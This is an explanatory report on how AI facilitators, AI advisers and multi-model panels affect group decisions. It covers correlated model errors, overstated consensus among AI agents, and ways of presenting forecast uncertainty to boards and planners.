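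| AI facilitator | GPT-5, when the evaluator saw a strong need | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds |
| Interventions | Summaries, nudges and a devil's advocate | Invitations to contribute and a list of pros and cons |
| Pay | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote | Flat fee |
| Best option chosen, without and with AI | 32.6% and 56.5% | 31% and 23% |

The members' initial preferences probably matter most. In the hiring task the members disagreed from the start, and one of them was already arguing for A. In the city task all five arrived with the same wrong favourite, so they had to weigh new facts against an opinion that every colleague seemed to confirm. The lack of a devil's advocate may matter too, because that role is meant for groups that agree early on a wrong answer. Testing the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task would do much to settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

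Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy in this experiment as well. In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members named the same city when asked what the group had decided, yet about three quarters of all groups chose the wrong one. Members were reporting the group's decision, not voting privately, so some may have disagreed with it, which would make the apparent consensus even less informative.

A board whose directors have all read the same optimistic paper is more like the city groups than the hiring groups. An assistant could help the directors cover more of the evidence without changing the opinion they started with.

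### When no answer is right

In many group decisions, such as how to divide a budget, members disagree about values as well as facts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations among charities. In each round, the group talked for five minutes, and then each member chose an allocation individually. The researchers told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over where the money went.

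AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, even with this incentive and a prompt that asked the model to help the group reach consensus, so a facilitator doesn't always push a group towards one answer. Disagreement about which cause matters more may be harder to settle in five minutes than disagreement about who has more exceptional ratings.

An AI facilitator may still change the group's decision. In an exploratory analysis, the facilitators shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, while the overall level of agreement stayed the same. On a budget of £1 million, a shift of that size would move £55,000. With no right answer to compare against, a group would have trouble noticing the shift, let alone judging whether it was an improvement.

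The participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive. But neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the result. So a project team's approval of its AI facilitator is not evidence that everyone has had a say.

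People's reactions also depend on how the facilitator addresses them. In the hiring experiment, participants rated the shared facilitator above the private ones on seven of eight questions, and some disliked the idea that colleagues were getting different messages. In the city experiment, the AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and participants found the AI more distracting. The AI also addressed members by name far more often. This prompted some to contribute, but one complained that it felt "like it singled me out".

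### The devil's advocate before and after AI

Groups used devil's advocates long before they had language models, appointing one member to argue against the favourite option so that the others had to defend it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of this technique. An appointed advocate may not believe the argument, may annoy powerful colleagues and can't represent doubts that others have kept to themselves. Anonymous comments are of limited help in a small group, where everyone can guess who wrote them.

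A model has no career to protect, which makes it an obvious candidate for arguing against the majority. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a participant in a junior role felt less isolated after the AI did this: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another participant saw little point in the extra effort if the group was going to reach the same decision anyway.

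Lee and colleagues then tried to protect a dissenter more directly. They formed 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send it a private objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Because the AI still posted its own counterarguments, the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from the junior.

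The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. The disguised messages got juniors to participate more but left them feeling less safe to speak and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected anonymity to help. One possible reason is that a junior whose objection appears under the AI's name may have to watch the seniors dismiss it as routine output from a machine, without being able to defend it.

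The disguise also removes information that the group needs. An engineer who objects to a design may know something the others don't. An objection from an AI that objects whenever people agree too quickly provides no such clue, because the AI would have objected to a sound design too. It may still prompt someone to mention a forgotten fact, but a group that can't tell the two kinds of objection apart may ignore the engineer or waste time on a doubt that nobody holds.

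### Do groups rely on AI more than individuals?

Facilitators usually keep their opinions to themselves, but many AI assistants recommend an answer. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* that groups were less likely than individuals to catch an AI's errors. They asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a statistical risk tool that many US states have used, rather than from a language model.

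| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Final answer correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and the harms roughly cancelled out. The difference in accuracy was not significant.

Simple arithmetic could account for part of the difference in reliance. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of siding with the AI, a majority of them will do so about 65% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the discussion. Chiang and colleagues required each group to agree on a prediction, which may have increased reliance because some groups used the AI to break a deadlock. One member wrote in the chat, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

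This is a particularly bad way to lose uncertainty, because the members' failure to agree was evidence that the case was hard. The prediction they turned to was right on only about 57% of the cases in the experiment, and anyone who saw only their final answer would not know they had disagreed.

Individuals were much less confident in their answers when they went against the AI. Groups were not, and this was their one advantage. When a group correctly overruled the AI, its members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. People may find it easier to act on a doubt when their colleagues share it.

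Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found by contrast that groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for a chatbot's wrong one. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six groups of four, along with answers from a simulated chatbot that was wrong on six of the puzzles. The groups' final answers were right on 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals using the same chatbot.

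Six groups of students are too few to overturn the earlier result, but the findings may conflict because the tasks differ. One person who has solved a logic puzzle can correct the whole group by showing the others why the chatbot is wrong, but nobody can prove in a chat that a particular defendant won't reoffend. Most of the forecasts that boards and project teams discuss are more like the question about the defendant, so a director may be right to doubt the assistant's sales figure but unable to prove to the others that it is wrong.

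## AI panels in place of human discussion

Some groups go beyond using one assistant and have several AI agents discuss a decision, each in a role such as finance director or hostile investor. The group then reads the result. This takes minutes and spares the members an argument, and if the agents all agree, the answer looks well tested.

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes executives who rehearse difficult board discussions with digital replicas of their colleagues, and companies that ask for AI specialists to fill gaps in their directors' knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), the chief executive of Markup AI created a "fantasy board" with AI versions of Steve Jobs, Warren Buffett and Oprah Winfrey, though he warns that such agents "miss a lot of cues".

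Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a simpler kind of panel called Model Council. It sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model merges their answers. Thomson Reuters explains that the product treats agreement among the three as a sign of confidence. CIOL, a technology news site, adds that users can "move faster" when the models agree and should investigate further when they don't.

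Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, had a board of AI agents and groups of people discuss the same business case. Evaluators rated the AI board significantly higher on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusivity and planning, while the human groups lost focus and overlooked data. But such ratings can't show how often an AI board's conclusions turn out to be right, or how strongly agreement among its members supports a conclusion.

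### Five advisers who make the same mistakes

Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five will be right on 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of questions and all five will be wrong on 0.3⁵ = 0.2%, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right.

Now suppose that on 40% of questions all five advisers reason the same way and give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. On the rest, they answer independently, as before. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then 0.4.

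| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 78% |
| All five agree | 17% | 50% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99% | 76% |

A board with the second panel will see unanimous answers three times as often, but each is only slightly more likely to be right than a single adviser's answer, which is right 70% of the time.

Copies of one model make correlated errors, whatever roles they play. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers from OpenAI models asked each question 50 times. On hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so strong agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a better sign of correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini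 when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of the strongly agreed answers wrong compared with 42% overall. Both models are old now. Averaging repeated forecasts still helps, but it can't remove an error that all the runs share.

### Models from different companies

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and five models to 1.96. With this correlation, no number of models could exceed about 2.6.

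When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that independent models would have been right about 99.98% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but it did not make an answer nearly certain. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators chose it, so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings. Samples of ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

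*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the three pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors each combined models from different companies, with a Claude and Gemini pair ranking highest. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so a team that picks the best model from each company may get less variety than it hoped for.

Different AI models also seem to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' judgment overlaps, because each error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question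 would have perfectly correlated errors.

Variety also matters less than accuracy. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%.

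Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in practice, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly.

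### Replaying 100 human discussions

These tests had models answer separately. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), the agents talked to each other, and the results can be compared with human discussions.

The human groups had solved a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it.

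Shao created one agent for each participant in 100 of these groups. Each agent started from the answer its participant had given before the discussion, and did not see what the people had said to each other. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat mode or reasoning mode.

How often the human groups reached full consensus depends heavily on how one counts:

| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
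|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, using the last recorded choice of people who had dropped out | 100 | 24.0% |
| Everyone's, but only in groups where all members posted | 45 | 51.1% |
| Only answers that people actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only those of members who posted at least once | 100 | 57.0% |

About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. If three members settle on A and 7, and a fourth chose A and 4 at the start but never posted, the first rule counts the group as split and the last counts it as unanimous. Nobody knows whether the silent member disagreed or was just away.

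The agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke. People reached full consensus in 51.1% of these groups, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the preplanned comparison, which covered all 100 groups, showed a larger gap.

The original puzzle is famous, so the model may have known the answer. Shao therefore replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, and kept the logic the same. The table shows the outcomes as shares of all groups, using the strictest count for people:

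| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% | 76.0% |
| Chat mode, original | 54.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| Reasoning mode, original | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Chat mode, reworded | 36.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded | 24.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% |

In reasoning mode, the agents almost always agreed on both versions, but they were usually wrong on the reworded one. Someone who saw only the level of agreement could not have told the two versions apart. The reworded rule is less natural, which may explain some of the errors. No human groups tried it.

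Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents unable to see each other's messages. In chat mode, 31.0% of these groups gave the same answer, and about 85% of those were right. When the agents could talk, 87.0% of groups agreed, but only about 63% of those were right. Discussion roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26.3% to 55.0%, but it raised the share that agreed on a wrong answer almost sevenfold, from 4.7% to 32.0%. In reasoning mode, 91.0% of groups agreed without discussion, which suggests that they were mostly one model solving the same puzzle several times.

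Only 34.6% of the agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept their starting answer. Real people change their minds too, but when someone rehearses a meeting with replicas of colleagues, an agent may drop a sceptical colleague's objection much sooner than the colleague would. Telling the agents to stay in role reduced consensus in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting answer at every turn didn't reduce it further.

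The evidence comes mainly from one model and one logic puzzle. A second model, Qwen3 14B, also agreed too often, with 65.7% of its groups reaching consensus, compared with 24.0% of human groups on the strictest count. But when Shao replayed five student discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but an AI panel could plausibly overstate agreement on factual questions and understate it on questions of values.

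### How people respond to several AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people made the final decision themselves after hearing from one, three or five AI advisers. Each of the 260 participants in this part of the study made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the other person again.

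Three advisers were better than one on two of the subjects. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating from about 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. Adding advisers did not consistently make people follow the advice more often either. What mattered much more was whether the advisers agreed, as these results for panels of three show:

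| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer when it was unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched when it was split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a right answer when the whole panel was wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer when a 2–1 majority was wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |

People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after divided advice. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Following the majority was often sensible, because the advisers tended to agree on the cases they got right. But when all three advisers were wrong, most people who had started with the right answer gave it up.

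With five advisers, a single dissenter made people noticeably less likely to change their answers on reoffending and dating. But they also rejected correct advice more often, following a correct majority on reoffending only 35% of the time when one adviser dissented, compared with 68% when all five agreed. A 3–2 split lowered confidence on income and reoffending and did not improve accuracy on any subject. Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone in a test with another 88 people, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

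These advisers were decision trees, simple statistical models that Tsuchiya and Baba selected to be equally accurate (70%) but to differ on individual cases. GPT-4o only wrote their explanations. A panel of chatbots would probably be less varied, so its agreement would be weaker evidence. If people respond to that agreement in the same way, they will still give up just as many of their own doubts.

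### When a panel can help

An AI panel is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones. In Kohli's test, when panel members disagreed at all, the majority was wrong more than a third of the time, which is a good reason for a person to look at the question. Birchall reports that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, but they then lose the warning that disagreement provides, as did the deadlocked groups in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues.

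A panel can also produce correct answers that a single model would miss. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and 84.3% for a majority vote of the 15. Merging the answers can also lose the minority view, as minutes can. A legal team would therefore do better to ask for every distinct answer, with its reasons, and check them against the law than to ask for the majority answer.

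Agreement should be stronger evidence when the advisers have different information. In the supplier example, a team could give one model the supplier's delivery record, another the engineers' emails, and a third only the industry's usual rate of late deliveries. If all three estimate about a 30% chance of delay, a mistake in one source can't explain the match. If the estimates differ, the team can look for the reason in the documents. The models should answer before they see each other's estimates, since discussion made the chat agents' agreement less reliable. None of these studies tested such a panel, and models that read different documents may still misjudge them in similar ways.

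A team with enough past questions with known answers can measure how independent its advisers are by calculating the correlation between their errors and putting it into the formula for effective votes. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions. Few boards have that many, and those that don't would be wise to count five agreeing chatbots as about two independent advisers.

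## How specialists present model output to decision makers

Few boards see a model's raw output. Usually an analyst runs the model, chooses which results to show and explains what they mean. In doing so, the analyst can add caveats that were missing from the output or remove ones that it included.

Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, studied how planners made these choices at two regional planning organizations in the western United States, called Ocean and Mountain in the paper. Both organizations used the same simulation tool, UrbanSim, to plan for the next 20 years, but they presented its output differently. The study draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Its main finding is that the presentation affected how certain the future looked to laypeople and how much they listened to the planners.

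### What UrbanSim produces

UrbanSim simulates a region's growth one household at a time. According to UrbanSim's *Parcel Level Model*, each simulated household lives in a particular building and decides every year whether to stay or move. Those that move choose among the vacant homes based on factors such as price, access and neighbourhood.

*UrbanSim (Parcel-Based Land Use Model)*, from the Seattle area's planning agency, PSRC, lists the tool's outputs, including a growth projection for every year to 2040 and predicted development on each parcel, or plot of land. Total growth comes from a separate economic forecast, and UrbanSim predicts where in the region it will go. If that forecast is too high, the parcel map will show too many new buildings, however detailed the map is.

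Even when a model predicts the total for an area correctly, its prediction for any one parcel is much less certain. Suppose each of 100 similar parcels has an independent 30% chance of getting an apartment block by 2040. The expected total is 30 blocks, and the actual number will probably be between 21 and 39. But a map of one simulated future shows 30 blocks on particular parcels. If the real future is another draw from the same chances, only about 9 of those parcels will get a block. Residents who look up their own street on the map will see a building or an empty plot on each parcel, but not the 30% chance.

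According to Leonardi and Leavell, UrbanSim gave highly speculative scenarios the same visual polish and apparent precision as its more reliable predictions. Automatic drawing could explain this. Purdue University's *UrbanVision Features* describes a related system, UrbanVision, that automatically built 3D city models from simulation results. Unless someone also supplies the probability of each building and a way to show it, software like this will draw a nearly certain building and an unlikely one in the same way.

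Staff can also replace a prediction with their own number. UrbanSim's *Scenario Modeling* describes a "refinement" feature that lets them set, for example, how many households a place will have in a given year. This is useful when local people spot a mistake, but it could also make a political target look like a forecast.

### What the planners did

When Ocean's planners presented models to the public, they stressed how fine-grained the data were and how sophisticated the computing was, and they used 3D graphics. Mountain's planners mostly showed ordinary charts and graphs. They wanted enough detail for a useful conversation, but not so much that the results looked more certain than they were.

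Mountain had another reason for leaving things out besides uncertainty. One of its modellers had learned from working with city and county commissioners that busy policymakers don't want too many details: "They will skim it and trash it." So Mountain may have avoided some false precision simply because its staff knew what commissioners would read.

Ocean showed its scenarios directly to stakeholders, such as local officials and community groups, who became so emotionally immersed that the line between the model and the real region blurred. Mountain limited laypeople's part in the modelling and kept that work separate from "visioning", in which people discuss what they want their region to become. Residents could therefore ask for a livelier town centre without seeing a finished one on a screen.

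Planners also differed in how they interpreted the results. Leavell told Cambridge Judge Business School that Ocean's experts used the language of "this will happen". Mountain's planners used UrbanSim alongside other exploratory tools and treated its output as an aid to their own judgment.

Leonardi and Leavell describe this as a difference between representations *of* the future and representations *for* the future. Suppose a map shows 4,000 new homes around a proposed railway station. A council could treat the map as a representation of the future and conclude that 4,000 homes are coming, or use it as a representation for the future, to discuss how many homes the station would need to cover its costs and what to do if only half the homes are built.

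Ocean's approach was "enhancement", amplifying what the technology can do, while Mountain's was "modulation", toning down what its output appears to show. Enhancement produced "artificial certainty", the illusion that the future can be known.

### What happened to the planners

Ocean's stakeholders believed the scenarios showed what would happen. Once they thought they could see the future for themselves, they had little reason to ask a planner to interpret it. The tool marginalised the planners who had promoted it, and Leonardi and Leavell report that this loss of authority hindered effective decision-making.

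Mountain's stakeholders continued to see the models as abstract and separate from real outcomes. They remained aware of the uncertainty and still needed the planners to turn their hopes for the region into concrete plans.

*How the map becomes the territory* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2024), an earlier theoretical paper by the same researchers, suggests how a group might notice that it has begun to mistake a model for reality. One sign is that people say "this will happen" instead of "this might happen" and nobody objects. Another is that they forget they could change the model's assumptions and stop asking to see other scenarios. Even engineers need reminding, and one set of training manuals for car designers repeated the warning "Don't Believe That Model Is Reality" at the start of every chapter.

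When people act on a forecast, it is harder to check against the outcome. The 2024 paper gives the example of the Black–Scholes model for pricing stock options, which was inaccurate when it first appeared in 1973. Traders began to use it, and their trading moved prices closer to its predictions. Similarly, a council that expects one district to grow may build a road there, and the road may attract the growth. The forecast would then look accurate, even though another district might have grown instead if the road had gone there.

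The same paper warns that people who don't believe a model at all may fail to act. A council that treats every flood projection as just another opinion might never build a flood wall.

### Other explanations for the difference

With only two sites, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from how planners presented the model. Woo's (2017) dissertation, *Collaboration Life Cycle*, which Leonardi co-supervised, also compares two regional planning organizations and also draws on 110 interviews, 37 with the organizations' own planners and 73 with people from other groups involved in the planning. Leonardi and Leavell thank Woo for collecting data. The two studies therefore probably share much of their fieldwork, although Woo reports only about 20 hours of observation. If so, most of the interviews date from before mid-2017.

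Woo's regions were in the Southwest and on the West Coast, so they may well be Mountain and Ocean respectively. They differed in much more than their graphics:

| | Southwestern region | West Coast region |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Four counties, about 900,000 people | Nine counties, more than 100 cities |
| Planning organization's staff | 15 | More than 100 |
| Education | State ranked near the bottom nationally | Two cities among the ten most educated in the country |
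| Public involvement | Planners struggled to interest people | Well-informed groups, some of which had sued |
| Organization | One body for all regional planning | Two bodies, in the middle of a merger |

Well-informed groups that are prepared to sue might sideline planners whatever kind of chart they see. A merger can also weaken planners' authority, at least until everyone knows who is in charge. An organization in the Southwest with 15 staff and too many projects may have had little time for elaborate presentations.

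Experiments on chart formats can isolate the effect of a display by randomly assigning who sees which version. But they rarely follow the same officials and planners through years of meetings, as a field study can. A stronger field study would compare many planning organizations, or follow a few that change how they present the same tool.

The results also concern how people understood the models and whether they relied on the planners. They don't show that Mountain made better plans. UrbanSim's scenarios extend about 20 years ahead, so it will be a long time before anyone can compare most of them with what was built.

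### The planners' interest and the public's

Experts benefit from the conclusion that people still need experts. At Mountain, the planners kept their authority and the public remained aware of the uncertainty, but one can survive without the other. A planner can make the uncertainty visible by saying that the area around a station could gain between 1,000 and 6,000 homes and explaining why. Saying that the modelling is too complicated for outsiders protects the planner's position without telling them anything about the range.

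Mountain's approach can therefore turn into uncertainty absorption. Leaving out the exact position of each future building removes only precision that the forecast never had, but a council needs the assumptions behind the regional total to challenge that total. Leaving out either makes the presentation simpler, so a council can't tell from its simplicity which was left out.

Richmond, in *Mental Barriers to Learning and Creativity in Transportation Planning*, uses a case from Southern California to argue that analysts themselves rely too much on quantitative methods because these give "an illusion of science and certainty". Richmond also criticises politicians for being too easily swayed by vivid images of technology. Making the analyst the only person who can explain the model does little good if the analyst also believes this illusion of certainty.

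Restricting access to a model also makes decisions less democratic. The people who will live beside a new road have a stake in the forecast used to justify it, and they may know that a plot marked for housing floods every winter. *Participatory evaluation of agent-based land-use models* (Millington, Demeritt and Romero-Calcerrada, 2011) argues that having local stakeholders help evaluate land-use models may be preferable to other ways of judging them.

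Detailed model output can also encourage people to take part in planning. In UrbanSim's *Case Study* of the planning agency for southeast Michigan, the agency reports that moving to parcel-level modelling made communities more willing to participate, and that over 120 of them agreed to meet its staff. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, and it doesn't establish whether those communities took the maps too literally. But more people will plausibly come to a meeting about their own street than to one about regional totals.

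Ocean combined direct public exposure to the model with enhancement, and Mountain combined limited access with modulation, so comparing them can't show what would happen if planners gave the public full access but presented the results cautiously. For example, planners could let residents change the assumptions and see ten simulated futures instead of one. The residents in the earlier example might then find an apartment block on their street in three of the ten, which would reflect the model's output much more closely.

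### Presenting an AI-written forecast

UrbanSim is not a language model, although its *Our Mission* advertises its use of AI. The problem in the study that applies best to language models is that uncertain and well-supported results can look equally polished. A language model can write as fluently about a guess as about a figure from audited accounts, and often only the analyst who supplied the material knows which is which.

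Suppose an analyst at a retailer asks an assistant for a demand forecast so that the board can decide whether to build a warehouse. All the figures here are invented:

| Choice | Enhancement | Modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "41,300 orders a month by June 2028, including 3,815 from York" | "Probably 33,000 to 50,000 orders a month by mid-2028"; no figures for single cities, because they rest on one year of data |
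| Involving the board | Show a finished forecast on an animated map | Ask which assumptions the directors doubt, and rerun the forecast with those changed |
| Meaning | "This is the demand we will have to meet" | "The warehouse pays for itself above 38,000 orders, which is inside our range" |

A cautious forecast is better only if its range is sound. An analyst who makes up a wide range to look prudent adds uncertainty that the evidence may not support. The range should come from something the board can check, such as the errors in the company's past forecasts.

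Some of Mountain's methods will be harder to copy with chatbots, because analysts can't control access to the model. Few laypeople could run UrbanSim on their own, but any director can ask a chatbot for a demand forecast before a meeting. The analyst may then have to explain why the director's figure differs from the one in the board paper.

Language models also supply their own interpretation. Ocean's planners had to decide to say "this will happen", but an assistant may write that in its first draft, along with a persuasive explanation. If an analyst corrects the number but keeps the explanation, much of the false certainty remains.

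Testing how a forecast responds to different assumptions is also less dependable with an AI model. If an analyst changes an assumption in the prompt and the forecast rises by 10%, the cause may be the new assumption or ordinary variation between the model's answers. Running each version of the prompt several times would help the analyst tell which.

Some doubts can't be expressed as a range. Real World Data Science's *Beyond Quantification* (2025) argues that professional uncertainty is often about interpretation and ethics, and gives the example of a teacher who can't tell whether a student has misunderstood a text or read it in a way shaped by another culture. The retailer's analyst might have a similar doubt about whether last year's orders came from loyal customers or from people whose usual shop was closed. It would be better to explain this doubt to the board in a sentence than to hide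 it in a slightly wider range.

Analysts may hesitate to do any of this because, as Cambridge Judge Business School reports, experts risk seeming backward if they resist AI. If a director praises the animated map and asks why the other analyst gave only a range, both analysts will probably present animated maps next time.

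## Displays and meeting procedures that keep uncertainty in view

An analyst with a sound forecast range must still choose how to show it. The chair must decide when members see the forecast, what they write down beforehand and who checks the paper behind it. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on people deciding alone.

Suppose a project team needs a new product on sale before a trade fair opens on Monday 12 July, and it asks its assistant when the product will launch. The team could see the assistant's forecast in at least four ways.

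### One launch forecast, four displays

The simplest display is a single date, "Launch: week of 21 June". That is the most likely week, and it seems to leave two weeks to spare before the fair. The team can't tell from it whether missing the fair is a remote possibility or a serious risk.

A range such as "80% likely between 14 June and 16 July" is more informative. The fair opens inside the range, so the team now knows it could miss the fair. If the forecast leaves a 10% chance beyond each end, the chance of missing the fair must be above 10%. But it could be 12% or 40%, because the range doesn't show how likely each week inside it is. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), an experiment on uncertainty displays, makes a similar point about interval bars, whose width doesn't directly represent a probability.

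A fan chart shows a quantity over time, with shaded bands that widen into the future. The team could plot the share of launch tasks completed, as a solid line up to today and a fan after that. Suppose one band covers the middle 60% of outcomes, so that 20% lie below its lower edge. If that edge reaches 100% of tasks on Friday 9 July, there is a 20% chance that the team will still be working when the fair opens, though few people will get that figure from the chart at a glance. The chart also shows where the project should be in May, so the team can notice early if progress has fallen below the fan.

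In a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. The dots normally stack up above a time axis, but the table turns the plot on its side:

| Week beginning | Dots | Chance of launching by the end of that week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | ●● | 10% |
| 14 June | ●● | 20% |
| 21 June | ●●●●● | 45% |
| 28 June | ●●●● | 65% |
| 5 July | ●●● | 80% |
| 12 July | ●● | 90% |
| 19 July | ● | 95% |
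| 26 July | | 95% |
| 2 August | ● | 100% |

The team finds its chance of missing the fair by counting the dots from 12 July onwards. There are four, each representing 5%, so the chance is 20%. Nine dots fall in the week of 21 June or earlier, which gives the team a 45% chance of launching by the end of the week in the single-date forecast. It will probably miss that date, even though no other week is a more likely launch week.

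The plot is easy to make if the assistant can simulate the project 1,000 times. The analyst sorts the simulated launch dates and draws a dot for the 25th, the 75th, the 125th and so on up to the 975th. The plot's main weakness is that it can leave out unlikely extremes. A 1% chance of a disastrous six-month delay would probably get no dot, so the analyst should mention it in a sentence. A launch after the last dot, in early August, is also still possible.

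### Experiments with bus times

*When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), a study of bus apps, introduced the dotplot for small screens and compared it with density plots, which show probability as the area under a smooth curve. The variance of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times as high with density plots as with dotplots. This is a modest difference because variance is a squared measure. If estimates typically strayed by 10 percentage points with a density plot, they would stray by about 9.3 with a dotplot.

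Reading a probability more precisely doesn't guarantee a better decision, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions directly in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. In an online experiment, each participant used one of ten displays to decide when to catch a bus. The software then drew an arrival time at random from the forecast, showed participants what happened and paid them based on the result. For example, they could earn more by spending less time at the stop.

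With 50-dot plots, people's choices were worth an average of 97% of the best possible expected payoff (95% interval 95% to 98%). This was 5 percentage points (2 to 8) more than with a single predicted time, and their choices were also more consistent. People did nearly as well with a line showing the chance that the bus will have arrived by each minute, like the right-hand column of the launch table.

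Both displays worked better than text, and the results with text depended on which probability was stated. The launch forecast has the same problem. "65% likely by 2 July" and "90% likely by 16 July" are both correct, but they may leave quite different impressions, and neither gives the chance of launching in time for the fair.

Unlike most boards, participants in the experiment made many similar decisions and saw each result immediately. With the best displays, their average decision quality rose by about 5 points over the session. A team that launches one product a year gets hardly any such practice.

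Dotplots also need explaining. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people were unfamiliar with dotplots and found them fuzzier than density plots. In a second pilot that included an explanation, people ranked dotplots as more concrete. A sentence under the chart, such as "each dot is a 1-in-20 chance", would probably give readers most of the explanation they need.

### Animated outcomes

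A team can also show a forecast as an animation of possible outcomes, one per frame. In the launch example, about one frame in five would show a date too late for the fair. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that people compared two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with such animations than with static charts. For most questions about a single quantity, the formats did about equally well. Animation might therefore help a team judge which of two suppliers will deliver first, because members can count how often each one does. It would probably add little to a forecast of a single launch date, and it can't be printed.

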